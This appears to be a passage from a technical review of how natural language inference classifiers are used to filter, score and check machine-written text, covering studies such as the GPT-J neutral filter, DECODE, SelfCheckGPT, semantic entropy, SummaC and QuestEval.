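For the second part of their study, Mersinias and Mahowald used GPT-J, an openly available model with six billion parameters. They took 50 prompts from SCARECROW and generated eight continuations for each, using four strategies at two values of p, which made 400 texts. Under the control strategy, GPT-J wrote without a filter. The others accepted a sentence only if it met a condition:

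- neutral: P(neutral) > 0.85
- entailment: P(entailment) > P(contradiction)
- contradiction: P(contradiction) > P(entailment)

GPT-J first drafted a continuation. The classifier then compared the draft's first sentence separately with each sentence of the prompt. If the sentence met the condition every time, the program added it to the text and checked the next sentence against both the prompt and the accepted sentence. At the first failure, the program discarded that sentence and the rest of the draft, and GPT-J generated a new draft from that point. The process ended after seven failures in a row, or once the continuation had at least three sentences and more than 256 characters.

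Two undergraduates marked the four error types and gave each text a holistic rating from 1 to 5. The analysis covers 326 of the 400 texts, or about 41 for each combination of strategy and p, because the others lacked a second annotation or contained sensitive material. The students agreed on whether a text contained a given type of error 82 per cent of the time, against 56 per cent expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.59.

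| Strategy | Rating compared with control, p = 0.40 | Rating compared with control, p = 0.96 | Significant changes in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | +0.54 | +0.70 | At p = 0.96, fewer off-prompt and incoherent errors |
| Entailment | Lower, not significant | +0.49 | At p = 0.96, fewer off-prompt but more redundancy errors |
| Contradiction | Higher, not significant | About the same | At p = 0.40, more off-prompt errors |

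The neutral filter raised the ratings at both settings by more than half a point on a five-point scale. At low randomness it had no significant effect on any single error type, although redundancy improved the most. Mersinias and Mahowald report no significant change in self-contradiction under any strategy, even though the neutral filter blocks every sentence that the classifier gives a contradiction probability of 0.15 or more.

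These experiments suggest that the best filter depends on how the model tends to fail. At high randomness, the text drifts off topic, and favouring entailment keeps it close to the prompt. At low randomness, the text repeats itself, and favouring contradiction might reduce the repetition. Only the high-randomness claim is supported by a significant effect on ratings.

### Whether neutrality caused the improvement

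The neutral filter was stricter than the other two. A sentence with probabilities of 0.04 for entailment, 0.90 for neutral and 0.06 for contradiction would pass both the neutral and contradiction filters. With the entailment and contradiction probabilities swapped, it would pass the neutral and entailment filters. The entailment and contradiction strategies therefore probably produced mostly neutral text that leaned slightly one way. Mersinias and Mahowald chose these looser rules because a contradiction threshold of 0.85 would rarely have accepted anything, so the experiment did not compare neutral text with text that really follows from or contradicts what came before. It is also unclear whether the neutral filter worked because it selected neutral sentences or because it was the strictest.

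A bigger concern is that the filtered texts may be shorter than the controls. The control texts could run to 256 tokens including the prompt, or about a thousand characters at a typical four characters per token, while the filtered texts could stop soon after 256 characters. A shorter text has less room to drift off the subject, and its early sentences are likely to be the closest to the prompt. The neutral filter also favours short texts because each new sentence has to pass a comparison with every earlier one. If each comparison had an independent 90 per cent chance of passing, a sentence with five predecessors would pass only 59 per cent of the time.

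Length cannot be the whole explanation, because the contradiction strategy had the same stopping rules and did no better than the control at high randomness. A fairer control would have used the same rules but rejected sentences at random, as often as the neutral filter did. Without it, we cannot tell how much of the 0.70 came from the labels and how much from shorter texts and repeated attempts.

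The drop in off-prompt errors is surprising, given how little a neutral label revealed about relevance in the GPT-3 passages. Part of the explanation may be that the benefit is not specific to neutral text, since the entailment filter reduced these errors too. The classifier's training may also contribute, because even neutral pairs in MultiNLI are closely related. In one pair, the premise is a statement to a donor that all the students who gain from the gift are grateful, and the hypothesis is that there are hundreds of these students. A classifier trained on such pairs may be less confident that two unrelated sentences are neutral, and a threshold of 0.85 would then remove some irrelevant text by accident. Mersinias and Mahowald warn that their sentence pairs differ from the training data and that the labels do not have their usual meaning there. They treat a label only as a property of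 the text that may be useful.

They also do not report a direct test between the neutral and entailment strategies. At high randomness the two differ by 0.21 points, with about 41 texts in each group. The evidence that the neutral filter beat unfiltered GPT-J is much stronger than the evidence that it beat the entailment filter.

Two students at one university rated the texts. They learned from the guidelines that the study concerned NLI and that the texts came from eight combinations of settings. They saw only the prompt and the continuation for each item, but a difference in length could have helped them guess which texts were unfiltered.

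At a threshold of 0.85, the neutral filter would also reject most of the useful conclusions and deliberate repetitions that Merrill and colleagues found in human texts.

Mersinias and Mahowald call the method a proof of concept and consider it too slow for wide use. One pass over the 326 texts took about three hours on a data-centre GPU, or roughly half a minute per text. They also expected stronger models, especially those trained on human feedback, to make fewer of these errors and so benefit less from the filter.

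An earlier attempt, *Learning to Write with Cooperative Discriminators* (Holtzman et al., 2018), had less success. It steered an older kind of language model with several classifiers, one of which favoured sentences that were probably neutral to the preceding text. According to Mersinias and Mahowald, the full system improved the writing, but this NLI classifier had mixed results and did not help much on its own.

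### Neutral probability as a metric

A filter needs a yes-or-no decision for each sentence, but the same probabilities can also serve as a score for a finished text. Schmidtová, Javorský and colleagues (2022), in *DialogueScript*, made such a metric for computer-written film and theatre dialogue. Their NLI-Score compares the second sentence with the first, the third with the first two, and so on, and averages the neutral probabilities. For a text with sentences s₁ to sₙ,

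NLI-Score = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ P(neutral | premise s₁ … sₖ₋₁, hypothesis sₖ), summed over k = 2 to n

The reasoning is the same as for the filter: a high score should mean that the text has few contradictions and little repetition.

The experiment compared three systems that write scripts. The baseline was GPT-2 without further training. DialogueScript used three smaller GPT-2 models trained on film and television scripts, one each for positive, negative and even-tempered characters, and picked the next speaker at random. The third system used the same models but chose speakers by simulating who tends to address whom. Three judges rated 12 short excerpts from each system on a five-point scale.

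| System | NLI-Score | Consistency | Originality | Overall impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.40 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| DialogueScript, random order | 0.47 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| DialogueScript, simulated order | 0.46 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 3.8 |

NLI-Score had a Pearson correlation of 0.50 with the human consistency ratings. This was presumably computed across single excerpts, because the three system averages in the table correlate at about 0.96. With 36 excerpts, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.2 to 0.7. Even if the true correlation is 0.50, the score accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the ratings.

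The metric separates the baseline from the other two systems but gives those two almost the same score, with the one people preferred overall, by 3.8 to 3.3, scoring slightly lower. The similar scores are unsurprising because both systems write their lines with the same models and differ only in who speaks when and for how long. The judges found the simulated order much more original, which neutral probability does not measure.

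The judges were asked whether the characters were self-consistent, but NLI-Score compares each line with everything said before it by any character. A quarrel therefore lowers the score even if each character sticks to one position. When the preceding lines become too long for the classifier, the program also drops the earliest ones, so it could miss a contradiction of the opening scene.

### Contradiction as a sign of variety

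Contradiction has a different role when the texts are alternatives rather than parts of one text. A chatbot might draft five replies to the same message, including "You're right" and "I don't agree". These contradict each other, but a user would see only one reply. In *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, Stasaski and Hearst (2022) used such contradictions to measure how varied a set of replies is. Their metric, NLI Diversity, compares every pair of replies in both directions and adds 1 for a contradiction, 0 for a neutral pair and −1 for an entailment.

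They tested it on 400 conversations, each with several candidate replies. Ten people rated the variety of each set of replies. Crowd workers wrote half of the sets and were told either to repeat one idea in different words or to express different ideas. A language model wrote the rest. The table shows Spearman correlations with the human ratings.

| Measure | Replies written by people | Replies written by a model |
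|---|---|---|
| NLI Diversity | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| Number of contradictions | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| Number of neutral pairs | −0.08 | 0.05 |
| Number of entailments | −0.65 | −0.48 |

The number of neutral pairs has almost no relation to the ratings. Counting only entailments works as well as the full metric, so the metric seems to be useful mostly because it detects when one reply repeats another. Entailment also identified redundant passages in SCARECROW better than the other labels did.

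Stasaski and Hearst tried a version that scores neutral pairs as 1 instead of 0, and it correlated at 0.40 with the ratings of the human-written sets. If every set had the same number of replies, this version would equal the total number of pairs minus twice the number of entailments, and its correlation should have been 0.65. Either the sets varied in size or at least one of the reported figures is wrong.

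Stasaski and Hearst also used NLI Diversity to choose replies. Their program drew five replies and repeatedly replaced the one that added least to the variety, stopping after 20 replacements or once more than 10 of the 20 comparisons between replies were contradictions. NLI Diversity rose by an average of 137 per cent. Relevance, measured only by BLEU and BERTScore, stayed about the same. Nobody rated the new sets, which Stasaski and Hearst name as a limitation.

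Later work shows why more contradiction does not necessarily mean better text. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) applied the metric to Olmo 3, a family of openly released models, using 16 answers per prompt. On their scale, a score above 1 means contradictions outweigh entailments. On contested questions of value, a version trained to reason before answering stayed above 1, although its answers had become much more alike in meaning by another measure. Karouzos et al. could not tell whether the contradictions came from a real range of opinions or from incoherence.

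Their results in mathematics are clearer. When they stopped this model from reasoning first, its diversity score on school-level word problems rose from 0.70 to 0.87 and its accuracy fell by 18 per cent. The extra variety came from different wrong answers. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes its "NLI Diversity" as an average contradiction probability, but the formula averages P(entailment) over pairs of outputs and treats a lower value as more diverse.

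### Neutral labels on newer models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the GPT-J experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. It is therefore unknown whether a neutral filter would still improve a current model's text, or whether it would now do harm by removing useful conclusions. A smaller benefit is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested for it.

Better language models would not fix the ambiguity of the "neutral" label. Nighojkar, Laverghetta and Licato (2023) argue in *No Strong Feelings One Way or Another* that NLI collections use it both when an annotator finds no good reason to choose either entailment or contradiction and when there are good reasons for both. In one of their examples, two people are embracing and could be facing each other or both facing the same way, so whether a statement about the direction they face is true depends on how the reader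 pictures the scene. The case for neutral text is about sentences that add something new, and a sentence that repeats the premise on one reading and contradicts it on another does not obviously do that.

Nighojkar and colleagues also note that neutral is the most common label where annotators disagree and the least common where they all agree. They trained five classifiers on several four-label schemes, and all five did worst when one label covered every kind of disagreement. Splitting the neutral label by how far annotators agreed worked better. A single P(neutral), as in NLI-Score, cannot separate neutral items by level of agreement.

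The nearest evidence from newer models concerns relevance. *RECOM* (2026) compared sentences from five open models' answers to questions on the Reddit forum AskReddit with people's replies to the same questions. The models included Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The study used the same labels, but compared sentences with human answers rather than with earlier text. Between 60 and 76 per cent of the pairs were neutral. When answers were randomly paired with replies to different questions, 23.9 per cent of pairs were contradictions and 0.48 per cent were entailments, which leaves about 76 per cent neutral. Replies to a different question were thus at least as likely to be labelled neutral as replies to the same one. Entailment was rare, at 1.9 to 3.6 per cent of the real pairs, but four to seven times as common as in the mismatched pairs.

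## Absence of contradiction as a sign of quality

Requiring only that a text not contradict whatever it is compared with is weaker than requiring neutrality. Suppose a developer tells a chatbot to play a character who has two dogs. That description supports the reply "I have pets", leaves open "I work in a bank" and rules out "I have never owned an animal". A test for contradiction accepts the first two replies, a test for support accepts only the first, and a test for neutrality accepts only the second.

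### Opposite scores for the same label

NLI-Score, the metric for film and theatre scripts, gives its highest marks to neutral text. That does not suit a chatbot that should base its replies on a given passage, any more than it suits a summary. Honovich, Choshen and colleagues (2021), in *Q²*, built a faithfulness metric for such chatbots, adapting question-answering metrics for summaries. It works in four steps:

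1. A program marks the names and noun phrases in the reply.
2. A language model writes a question to which the marked phrase is the answer.
3. A second model looks for an answer to that question in the passage.
4. The program compares the two answers and averages the results over all questions.

One chatbot wrote that coffee is "very acidic" where its passage had "slightly acidic". The question "What is very acidic?" had no answer in the passage, so the score was 0.

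Two identical answers score 1. If the answers differ, an NLI classifier compares them, and a neutral pair gets a score based on the words they share. If a reply yields no usable question, the classifier compares the whole reply with the passage, and a neutral result scores 0.5. When Honovich and colleagues tested the metric on sentences about a chatbot's character, they counted neutral sentences as inconsistent because they reasoned that such sentences should rest on the character's description or the conversation so far.

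| Metric | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI-Score | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Q², comparing two answers | 1 | 0 to 1, by shared words | 0 |
| Q², comparing whole texts | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Q², test on characters | consistent | inconsistent | inconsistent |

No single value for the neutral label suits every reply. Honovich and colleagues mention BEGIN, a collection of chatbot replies with five labels. Three of these count as neutral in NLI terms: invented content, off-topic replies and generic replies. Invented content is a serious fault in a chatbot that reports facts, while a generic reply may simply be polite.

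Scoring neutral replies as 0.5 obscures these differences. Honovich and colleagues labelled 1,088 replies from two chatbots as consistent or inconsistent with a passage from Wikipedia. When they ran the NLI classifier on whole replies, the inconsistent replies of one chatbot averaged 0.50, the score they would have had if the classifier had labelled them all neutral. With a cut-off at 0.5, this simple metric classified 65 per cent of the replies correctly, and Q² classified 77 per cent correctly.

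Requiring support also causes errors. One chatbot said that purple was its favourite colour and correctly used the passage to add that purple lies between red and blue. Q² generated the question "What is purple?", took "my favorite color" as the reply's answer, and found a different answer in the passage.

### Fewer contradictions in conversation

Early chatbots could claim to be a lawyer in one reply and a doctor in the next. Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, tried to prevent this with an NLI classifier. They used Persona-Chat, a set of conversations in which each person plays a character described in a few sentences. Annotators reduced those sentences to short facts such as "I, have pet, dog". Two sentences with the same fact counted as entailment, two with incompatible facts counted as contradiction, and greetings counted as neutral. Contradiction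 was defined loosely, as any two statements where one character was unlikely to make both. A classifier trained on SNLI's photo captions got 47 per cent of these labels right, while the same kind of classifier trained on the new data got 90 per cent.

The chatbot picked its reply from a ranked list of candidates. Welleck and colleagues lowered the score s of any candidate that contradicted the character's description:

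new score = s − λ × (s₁ − sₖ) × c

Here s₁ and sₖ are the scores of the candidates ranked first and k-th, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and c is the classifier's confidence in the contradiction. The penalty does not apply to neutral candidates. With λ = 1 and k = 10, a top candidate classified as contradicting the description with c = 1 drops to the score of the tenth.

People then held 100 conversations with each version of the chatbot and marked its replies. After an adjustment for harsh and lenient annotators, the share of contradictory replies fell from 25 to 16 per cent, and the share that fitted the character rose from 27 to 35 per cent. These estimates have standard deviations of 6 to 8 points, so both differences could be due to chance. At least 48 per cent of replies from the original version and 49 per cent from the changed version had neither mark. Annotators also gave an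 overall score for how well the chatbot represented its character, rather than how good the conversation was, and this rose from 2.21 to 2.38 out of 5.

The next question is whether such a classifier finds the contradictions that people find. Nie, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *I like fish, especially dolphins*, had crowd workers continue existing conversations so that the last line contradicted something the same speaker had said. They trained a detector on this collection, called DECODE. The detector compares the last line with each earlier line by that speaker and outputs the highest probability of contradiction, so it does not count disagreements between speakers.

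Another detector, which took the whole conversation as one premise, was slightly more accurate than the line-by-line version on the workers' conversations (97 per cent against 93) but much less accurate on conversations with real chatbots (70 per cent against 85). When Nie and colleagues deleted the earlier lines that made the last line a contradiction, the whole-conversation detector was right only 34 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for the line-by-line version. It had apparently learned to recognise what deliberately contradictory lines look like without checking whether they contradicted anything earlier.

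Contradictions are rarer in ordinary use than in these balanced tests. In the raw chatbot conversations, people found 381 in 8,933 lines. The line-by-line detector caught 74 per cent of them, but only 24 per cent of its alarms were correct. These errors matter less when the scores are averaged. Across chatbots, the detector's mean score had a Pearson correlation of 0.81 with the rate of contradictions people marked. A developer could therefore use the mean score to compare how often chatbots contradict themselves, but not their overall quality, which the study did not correlate with the score.

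Nie and colleagues then used the detector to choose replies for BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters. They produced candidate replies with beam search, which keeps the most probable replies, and with top-k sampling, which draws each word at random from the most probable words.

| Method | Flagged by the detector (%) | Contradictory according to people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 38.1 | 38.3 |
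| Beam search with the detector | 22.7 | 32.0 |
| Top-k sampling | 29.0 | 31.8 |
| Top-k sampling with the detector | 1.1 | 25.6 |

Beam search often produced slight rewordings of one reply, so if the detector flagged the first, it flagged the rest too. Random sampling nearly always produced at least one reply that passed. The detector's flags fell by 96 per cent, but the contradictions that people found fell by only a fifth. The detector had missed at least 95 per cent of the contradictions that remained. The method improved the chatbot, but the detector's score no longer showed by how much.

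### Why bland replies pass

Many replies neither support nor contradict anything relevant. In *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked five judges to compare chatbots' replies with descriptions of the characters the chatbots were playing. The judges called most of the replies neutral, and the comparison gave no statistically significant result. When an NLI classifier was applied to replies written by people, it labelled 48 per cent as entailed by the description and about 1 per cent as contradicting it, leaving 51 per cent neutral. For the best chatbot in the study, about 75 per cent were neutral.

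Song and colleagues trained that chatbot with two rewards. The first, based on NLI, was the reply's highest entailment probability with any sentence of the description minus its highest contradiction probability, so a clearly neutral reply scored about zero. The second favoured replies that another classifier labelled as human. They also trained versions with only one of the rewards. In the table, perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real replies, so lower is better, and variety is the share of word pairs that are distinct.

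| Rewards | Contradictory replies (%) | Perplexity | Variety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1 | 34.5 | 8.2 |
| Naturalness only | 11.3 | 32.3 | 10.8 |
| NLI only | 7.2 | 41.3 | 5.2 |
| Both | 5.6 | 29.9 | 12.8 |

The NLI reward alone reduced contradictions but made the language less fluent and more repetitive. Adding the naturalness reward reduced contradictions further, improved fluency and reduced repetition. Low contradiction rates therefore occurred with both the worst and the best text in this comparison. In a separate quality test, judges gave the full system an average of 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 2, and the best rival 1.12. This rating depended partly on consistency, because any reply that contradicted the character automatically scored 0.

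A reply can contradict a description only by making a claim about something the description covers. If each claim has an independent 5 per cent chance of contradicting the description, a reply with one claim has a 95 per cent chance of being free of contradiction, and a reply with five has a 77 per cent chance. A reply such as "That's nice, tell me more" makes no such claim, so it can't contradict the description. A program that picks the least contradictory of many candidates will therefore tend to pick those that make the fewest claims. One rival system in Song and colleagues' study fits this pattern. It had the lowest contradiction rate of the rivals, 9 per cent, but judges found many of its replies uninformative, though relevant. Song and colleagues suggest that this was because it asked more questions.

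### Plot holes

A writer has more chances to contradict earlier facts in a story of thousands of words than in a short reply. Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tested whether programs can find continuity errors, which are events that conflict with facts established earlier in the story. They started with old fairy tales, myths and other short stories. A language model picked a fact from the first act and rewrote the story as if that fact were false. The researchers then joined the original first act to the rewritten later acts, and people checked that the result contained an error. The final test had 207 such stories and 207 unaltered ones, with an average length of 731 words.

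One method used an NLI classifier to compare every sentence with every other sentence in both directions. It classified 53 per cent of the stories correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. On a stricter score, which also required locating the error, it got 0.04 out of 1, while a program that always answered "no error" got 0.50.

The number of comparisons explains part of this failure. A story of 50 sentences has 2,450 ordered pairs. If the classifier wrongly labelled one pair in a thousand as contradictory, and these mistakes were independent, it would flag about 91 per cent of stories that contain no contradictions. Many of the mistakes occur because the classifier judges each pair of sentences without the surrounding context.

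Nine students of English literature judged 76 per cent of a sample of the stories correctly. Of the language models available in early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched them and most did considerably worse. On stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words, the best model, OpenAI's o1, reached only 61 per cent. Giving reasoning models more time to think usually did not help. These models are now old, and current ones may do better. Many of the errors involved ordinary features of fiction. Models reported a plot hole when a character was bluffing or only pretending to be kind, and some treated magic in a fairy tale as a logical mistake.

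Sclar and colleagues also used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to check stories that language models had retold, with a second step to verify its findings. The check flagged errors in 14 per cent of the original tales and in 27 to 53 per cent of the modern versions, depending on which model wrote them. It also flagged errors in more summaries than originals, 45 per cent against 31 per cent in the best case. In one original, a dragon in a year-long sleep is woken by his brothers and chases a prince. The summary left out the waking, so in it the dragon chases the prince while asleep. A summary like this can contradict itself even if every sentence in it is faithful to the original.

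The difference for the summaries is less certain than the one for the modern versions, because the originals were longer than the summaries and the detector was much less reliable on long texts.

None of this establishes that readers prefer stories with fewer contradictions. Sclar and colleagues did not collect ratings of enjoyment or quality. They do cite earlier work in which stories by GPT-4 scored higher than human ones for psychological depth, so machine-written stories may rate well on other qualities even if they tend to contain continuity errors. They also mention that Arthur Conan Doyle put Dr Watson's war wound in different places in different Sherlock Holmes stories, which has hardly harmed the stories' reputation. Literary scholars distinguish such harmless slips from errors on which the plot depends, but the test counted both.

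In a direct experiment, readers would rate the same story with and without a plot hole. No such study appears to have been published by December 2026. The paired stories in this test would be a natural starting point, but the altered versions also include rewriting by a language model, which could itself affect ratings.

### Comparing repeated answers

Many factual questions have no source or earlier conversation to check the answer against. One solution is to ask the model the same question several times. The replies should agree if the model has learned the answer and differ otherwise.

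Manakul, Liusie and Gales introduced a well-known method of this kind in *SelfCheckGPT* (2023). It has several versions, and the one based on NLI checks a long answer sentence by sentence:

1. The model writes a main answer, then several more answers to the same question with some randomness.
2. An NLI classifier takes one of the extra answers as the premise and a sentence from the main answer as the hypothesis.
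3. The program discards the neutral probability and rescales the other two, which gives P(contradiction) / (P(entailment) + P(contradiction)).
4. It averages this value over all the extra answers. A high average suggests that the model invented the sentence.

Discarding the neutral label gives odd results when an extra answer does not mention the subject of the sentence. With probabilities of 0.02 for entailment, 0.95 for neutral and 0.03 for contradiction, the rescaled value is 0.6, which looks like moderate evidence of a contradiction but depends on a difference of 0.01 between two very small probabilities.

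Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) described a different measure in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It groups short answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as one answer to a question about Australia's capital. The program then calculates

H = −Σ p log p

where p is the share of answers in each group, and the sum runs over all groups. (Another version weights the answers by the probabilities the model gave them.) If six of ten answers are Canberra, three are Sydney and one is Melbourne, the entropy with natural logarithms is 0.90. If all ten are Canberra, it is 0.

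Here a neutral pair counts as a disagreement. Strictly, "Canberra, a planned city" entails "Canberra" but not the reverse, so the two answers would form separate groups and raise the entropy, even though both are right.

Neither method can detect an error that the model always makes. Ten answers of "Sydney" also have an entropy of 0, and in *SelfCheckGPT* each extra answer would entail the false sentence. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They asked four language models questions about science and trivia, then collected 15 further answers to every question a model got wrong. If all 16 answers meant the same, they called the error self-consistent.

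In separate tests on the two kinds of error, high entropy had a ROC-AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 for detecting errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54, around or below the level of guessing, for self-consistent ones. The low values follow almost directly from the definition, because a self-consistent error has an entropy close to 0, while some correct answers vary a little and so look more suspicious.

Bigger models do not necessarily solve this. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with sizes from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a growing share of their mistakes. Tan and colleagues did not test 2026 models, but the problem does not depend on a particular model, since agreement alone cannot distinguish consistently wrong answers from consistently right ones.

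Comparing different models is more promising. Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore used a detector that draws on the internal activity of a second model as well as the first. The ROC-AUC for detecting Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on science questions rose from 0.79 to 0.87. Unlike semantic entropy, this detector needs labelled training examples.

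### How well agreement predicts correct answers

Published results for these methods also depend on how researchers decide which answers are correct. Many use ROUGE and count an answer as correct if it shares enough words with a reference answer. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) re-tested several detectors on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using GPT-4o mini instead of ROUGE to judge whether each answer was correct.

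Three people rated 200 of Mistral's answers, chosen to include many on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. Against these human labels, the judge had an F1 score of 0.83 and ROUGE had 0.57, where F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. The selection probably made ROUGE look worse than it would on ordinary answers, but the judge clearly agreed more with the human raters.

Changing the labels sharply lowered some detectors' scores. One that uses the model's confidence in its own words fell from a ROC-AUC of 0.85 to 0.58 for Mistral on questions from Google searches. The paper reports this as a 45.9 per cent drop because it divides by the lower figure; relative to the starting value, the drop is 31 per cent. Semantic entropy's average ROC-AUC over three sets of questions changed less, from 0.75 to 0.76 for Llama and from 0.78 to 0.71 for Mistral.

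Answer length is a much simpler signal than semantic entropy, which sorts answers by meaning, but it performed almost as well. Wrong answers tended to be longer, and when the models had seen a few example answers first, the average length of their repeated answers had a ROC-AUC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy also correlated with length, at 0.44 for Llama and 0.63 for Mistral, so some of its success may come from length.

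Quality involves more than correctness, and there is less evidence on whether agreement is associated with broader human ratings. Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026), in *Response drift across frontier large language models*, had 47 people ask ten models the same 62 questions and rate each response from 1 to 5 for how closely it matched an expert's answer. The researchers also measured how consistent each model's responses were.

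| Model | Consistency | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.846 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.845 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.825 | 1.8 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 0.723 | 1.9 |

The two most consistent models had the highest ratings, but DeepSeek was almost as consistent and was rated far lower. Mistral, the least consistent of the ten, was rated slightly higher than DeepSeek. Aledhari and colleagues acknowledge that a good response could score badly if it took a different approach from the expert's. DeepSeek's low rating therefore means that its answers were consistently unlike the expert's, but not necessarily that they were poor.

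## Support by a source: how it is scored and how well the scores agree with people

Comparing repeated answers is a way to check text without a source. When there is a source, such as the article a summary is based on or the passage a chatbot's reply draws on, a program can check the text against it directly. Researchers have built such programs from NLI classifiers, question-answering models, models trained for the task and, more recently, general-purpose language models.

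### Comparing sentences in pairs

The simplest check gives an NLI classifier the whole document as the premise and the whole summary as the hypothesis, and reports P(entailment). In one early attempt, this classified 52 per cent of summaries correctly, hardly better than guessing. In another, picking summaries by their NLI scores could increase the number of errors. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) argued in *SummaC* that the texts were too long. NLI classifiers learn mostly from pairs of single sentences, while a news article can have fifty sentences.

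In their example, a document has four sentences and a summary has three, the last of which has no support in the document. When the classifier received both texts whole, it gave entailment a probability of 0.91. SummaC instead pairs every document sentence with every summary sentence, which produced these entailment probabilities:

| | Summary sentence 1 | Summary sentence 2 | Summary sentence 3 |
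|---|---|---|---|
| Document sentence 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Document sentence 2 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 3 | 0.43 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Document sentence 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Highest in column | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

The simple version of SummaC takes the highest value in each column, which is the document's best support for that summary sentence, and averages these values. The average here is 0.67. Without the unsupported sentence, it would be 0.985.

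Averaging can hide an error in a longer text. If nine sentences in a summary score 0.98 and one scores 0.04, the summary scores 0.89. Using the lowest sentence score instead would expose the bad sentence, but then a single mistake by the classifier would give a good summary a low score.

A more elaborate version uses all the values in each column. It counts how many fall into each of 50 ranges and converts the counts into a score with weights learned from 10,000 artificial examples. On six sets of news summaries with human labels, balanced accuracy was 74.4 per cent for this version, 72.1 per cent for the simple version and 61.3 per cent for NLI on whole documents.

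Length explains the early failures only for some classifiers. With a classifier trained on MultiNLI alone, moving from whole texts to sentence pairs raised the simple version's balanced accuracy from 56.4 to 70.3 per cent. With one also trained on VitaminC, which pairs claims with sentences from revised Wikipedia articles, balanced accuracy was 72.1 per cent either way. Suitable training data can thus provide much of the benefit of splitting the text.

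Laban and colleagues also tested which NLI label to use. With their best classifier, the elaborate version reached 74.4 per cent using entailment probabilities alone, 72.5 using contradiction alone and 71.2 using neutral alone. With a classifier trained on a different collection, neutral probabilities gave only 55.8 per cent, while entailment and contradiction each gave 69.2. Because the program learns its weights, a high neutral probability can count against a summary here, whereas in the GPT-J filter it counts in a text's favour.

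### Questions in both directions

Q², the metric for chatbots described earlier, turns a reply into questions and looks for the answers in the source passage. *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) also turns the source into questions and looks for the answers in the summary. Suppose an article reports that a town council voted seven to two to close the library in May, and the summary reads "The council voted to close the library in June."

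QuestEval first measures precision, or how much of the summary the article supports. Much like Q², it generates a question for each name and noun in the summary, but it compares the summary's answer with the article's only by the words they share, from 0 for none to 1 for an exact match. "Who voted?" and "What will close?" score 1 each. "When will the library close?" scores 0, because the answer is June in the summary and May in the article. Precision is the average of the three scores, 0.67.

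The metric then measures recall, or how much of the article's important content the summary covers. This time the questions come from the article:

recall = Σ W × P(the summary contains an answer) / Σ W

The weight W is the estimated probability that a human-written summary would answer the question. Suppose the weights are 0.9 for who voted, 0.9 for what will close, 0.6 for when and 0.3 for the vote count. The summary leaves out only the vote count, so recall is 2.4 / 2.7, or 0.89. The wrong month does not lower recall, which depends only on whether the summary contains an answer, even a wrong one. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 0.76.

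A summary can therefore lose points for leaving something out, even if everything in it is faithful. This effect appears in the Pearson correlations with the experts' ratings in SummEval, the collection of rated news summaries.

| Metric | Consistency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| QuestEval, precision only | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| QuestEval, recall only | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| QuestEval, both | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| ROUGE-1 with 11 reference texts | 0.18 | 0.36 |
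| ROUGE-1 with one reference text | 0.11 | 0.19 |

The precision half works better alone for measuring faithfulness. However, it compares answers by the words they share, so "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics" score 0 even though they name the same organization.

QuestEval is also slow, since it runs two models on many questions. In a speed test by Laban and colleagues, it processed about 23 documents a minute on one GPU, compared with about 430 for SummaC.

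### Models trained to check claims

Ordinary NLI datasets contain few claims that depend on several sentences scattered through a document. Researchers trained the AlignScore and MiniCheck models with such claims in mind.

*Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes AlignScore as a model trained on seven tasks, including NLI, question answering and paraphrase detection. Its developers turned every training example into a pair of texts with a label for how well they match. To score a text, AlignScore splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens and the text into sentences. It finds each sentence's highest score against any chunk and averages these scores, as SummaC does with smaller pieces of the source.

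MiniCheck labels one sentence at a time as supported or unsupported, with no separate neutral label. *MiniCheck* (2024) shows why this can be difficult, using a one-sentence summary of an interview about airline delays. According to the summary, some airlines say that they cannot control the weather or labour problems, and experts reject this view. The sentence makes four claims, because the airlines and the experts each have a view on both weather and labour. The expert in the interview accepts the excuse about weather and rejects only the one about labour. The sentence is therefore unfaithful, even though the source supports three of its four claims.

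The developers made training examples of this kind artificially:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into separate facts.
2. GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact, which support it only in combination.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all of these sentences, so it supports the claim.
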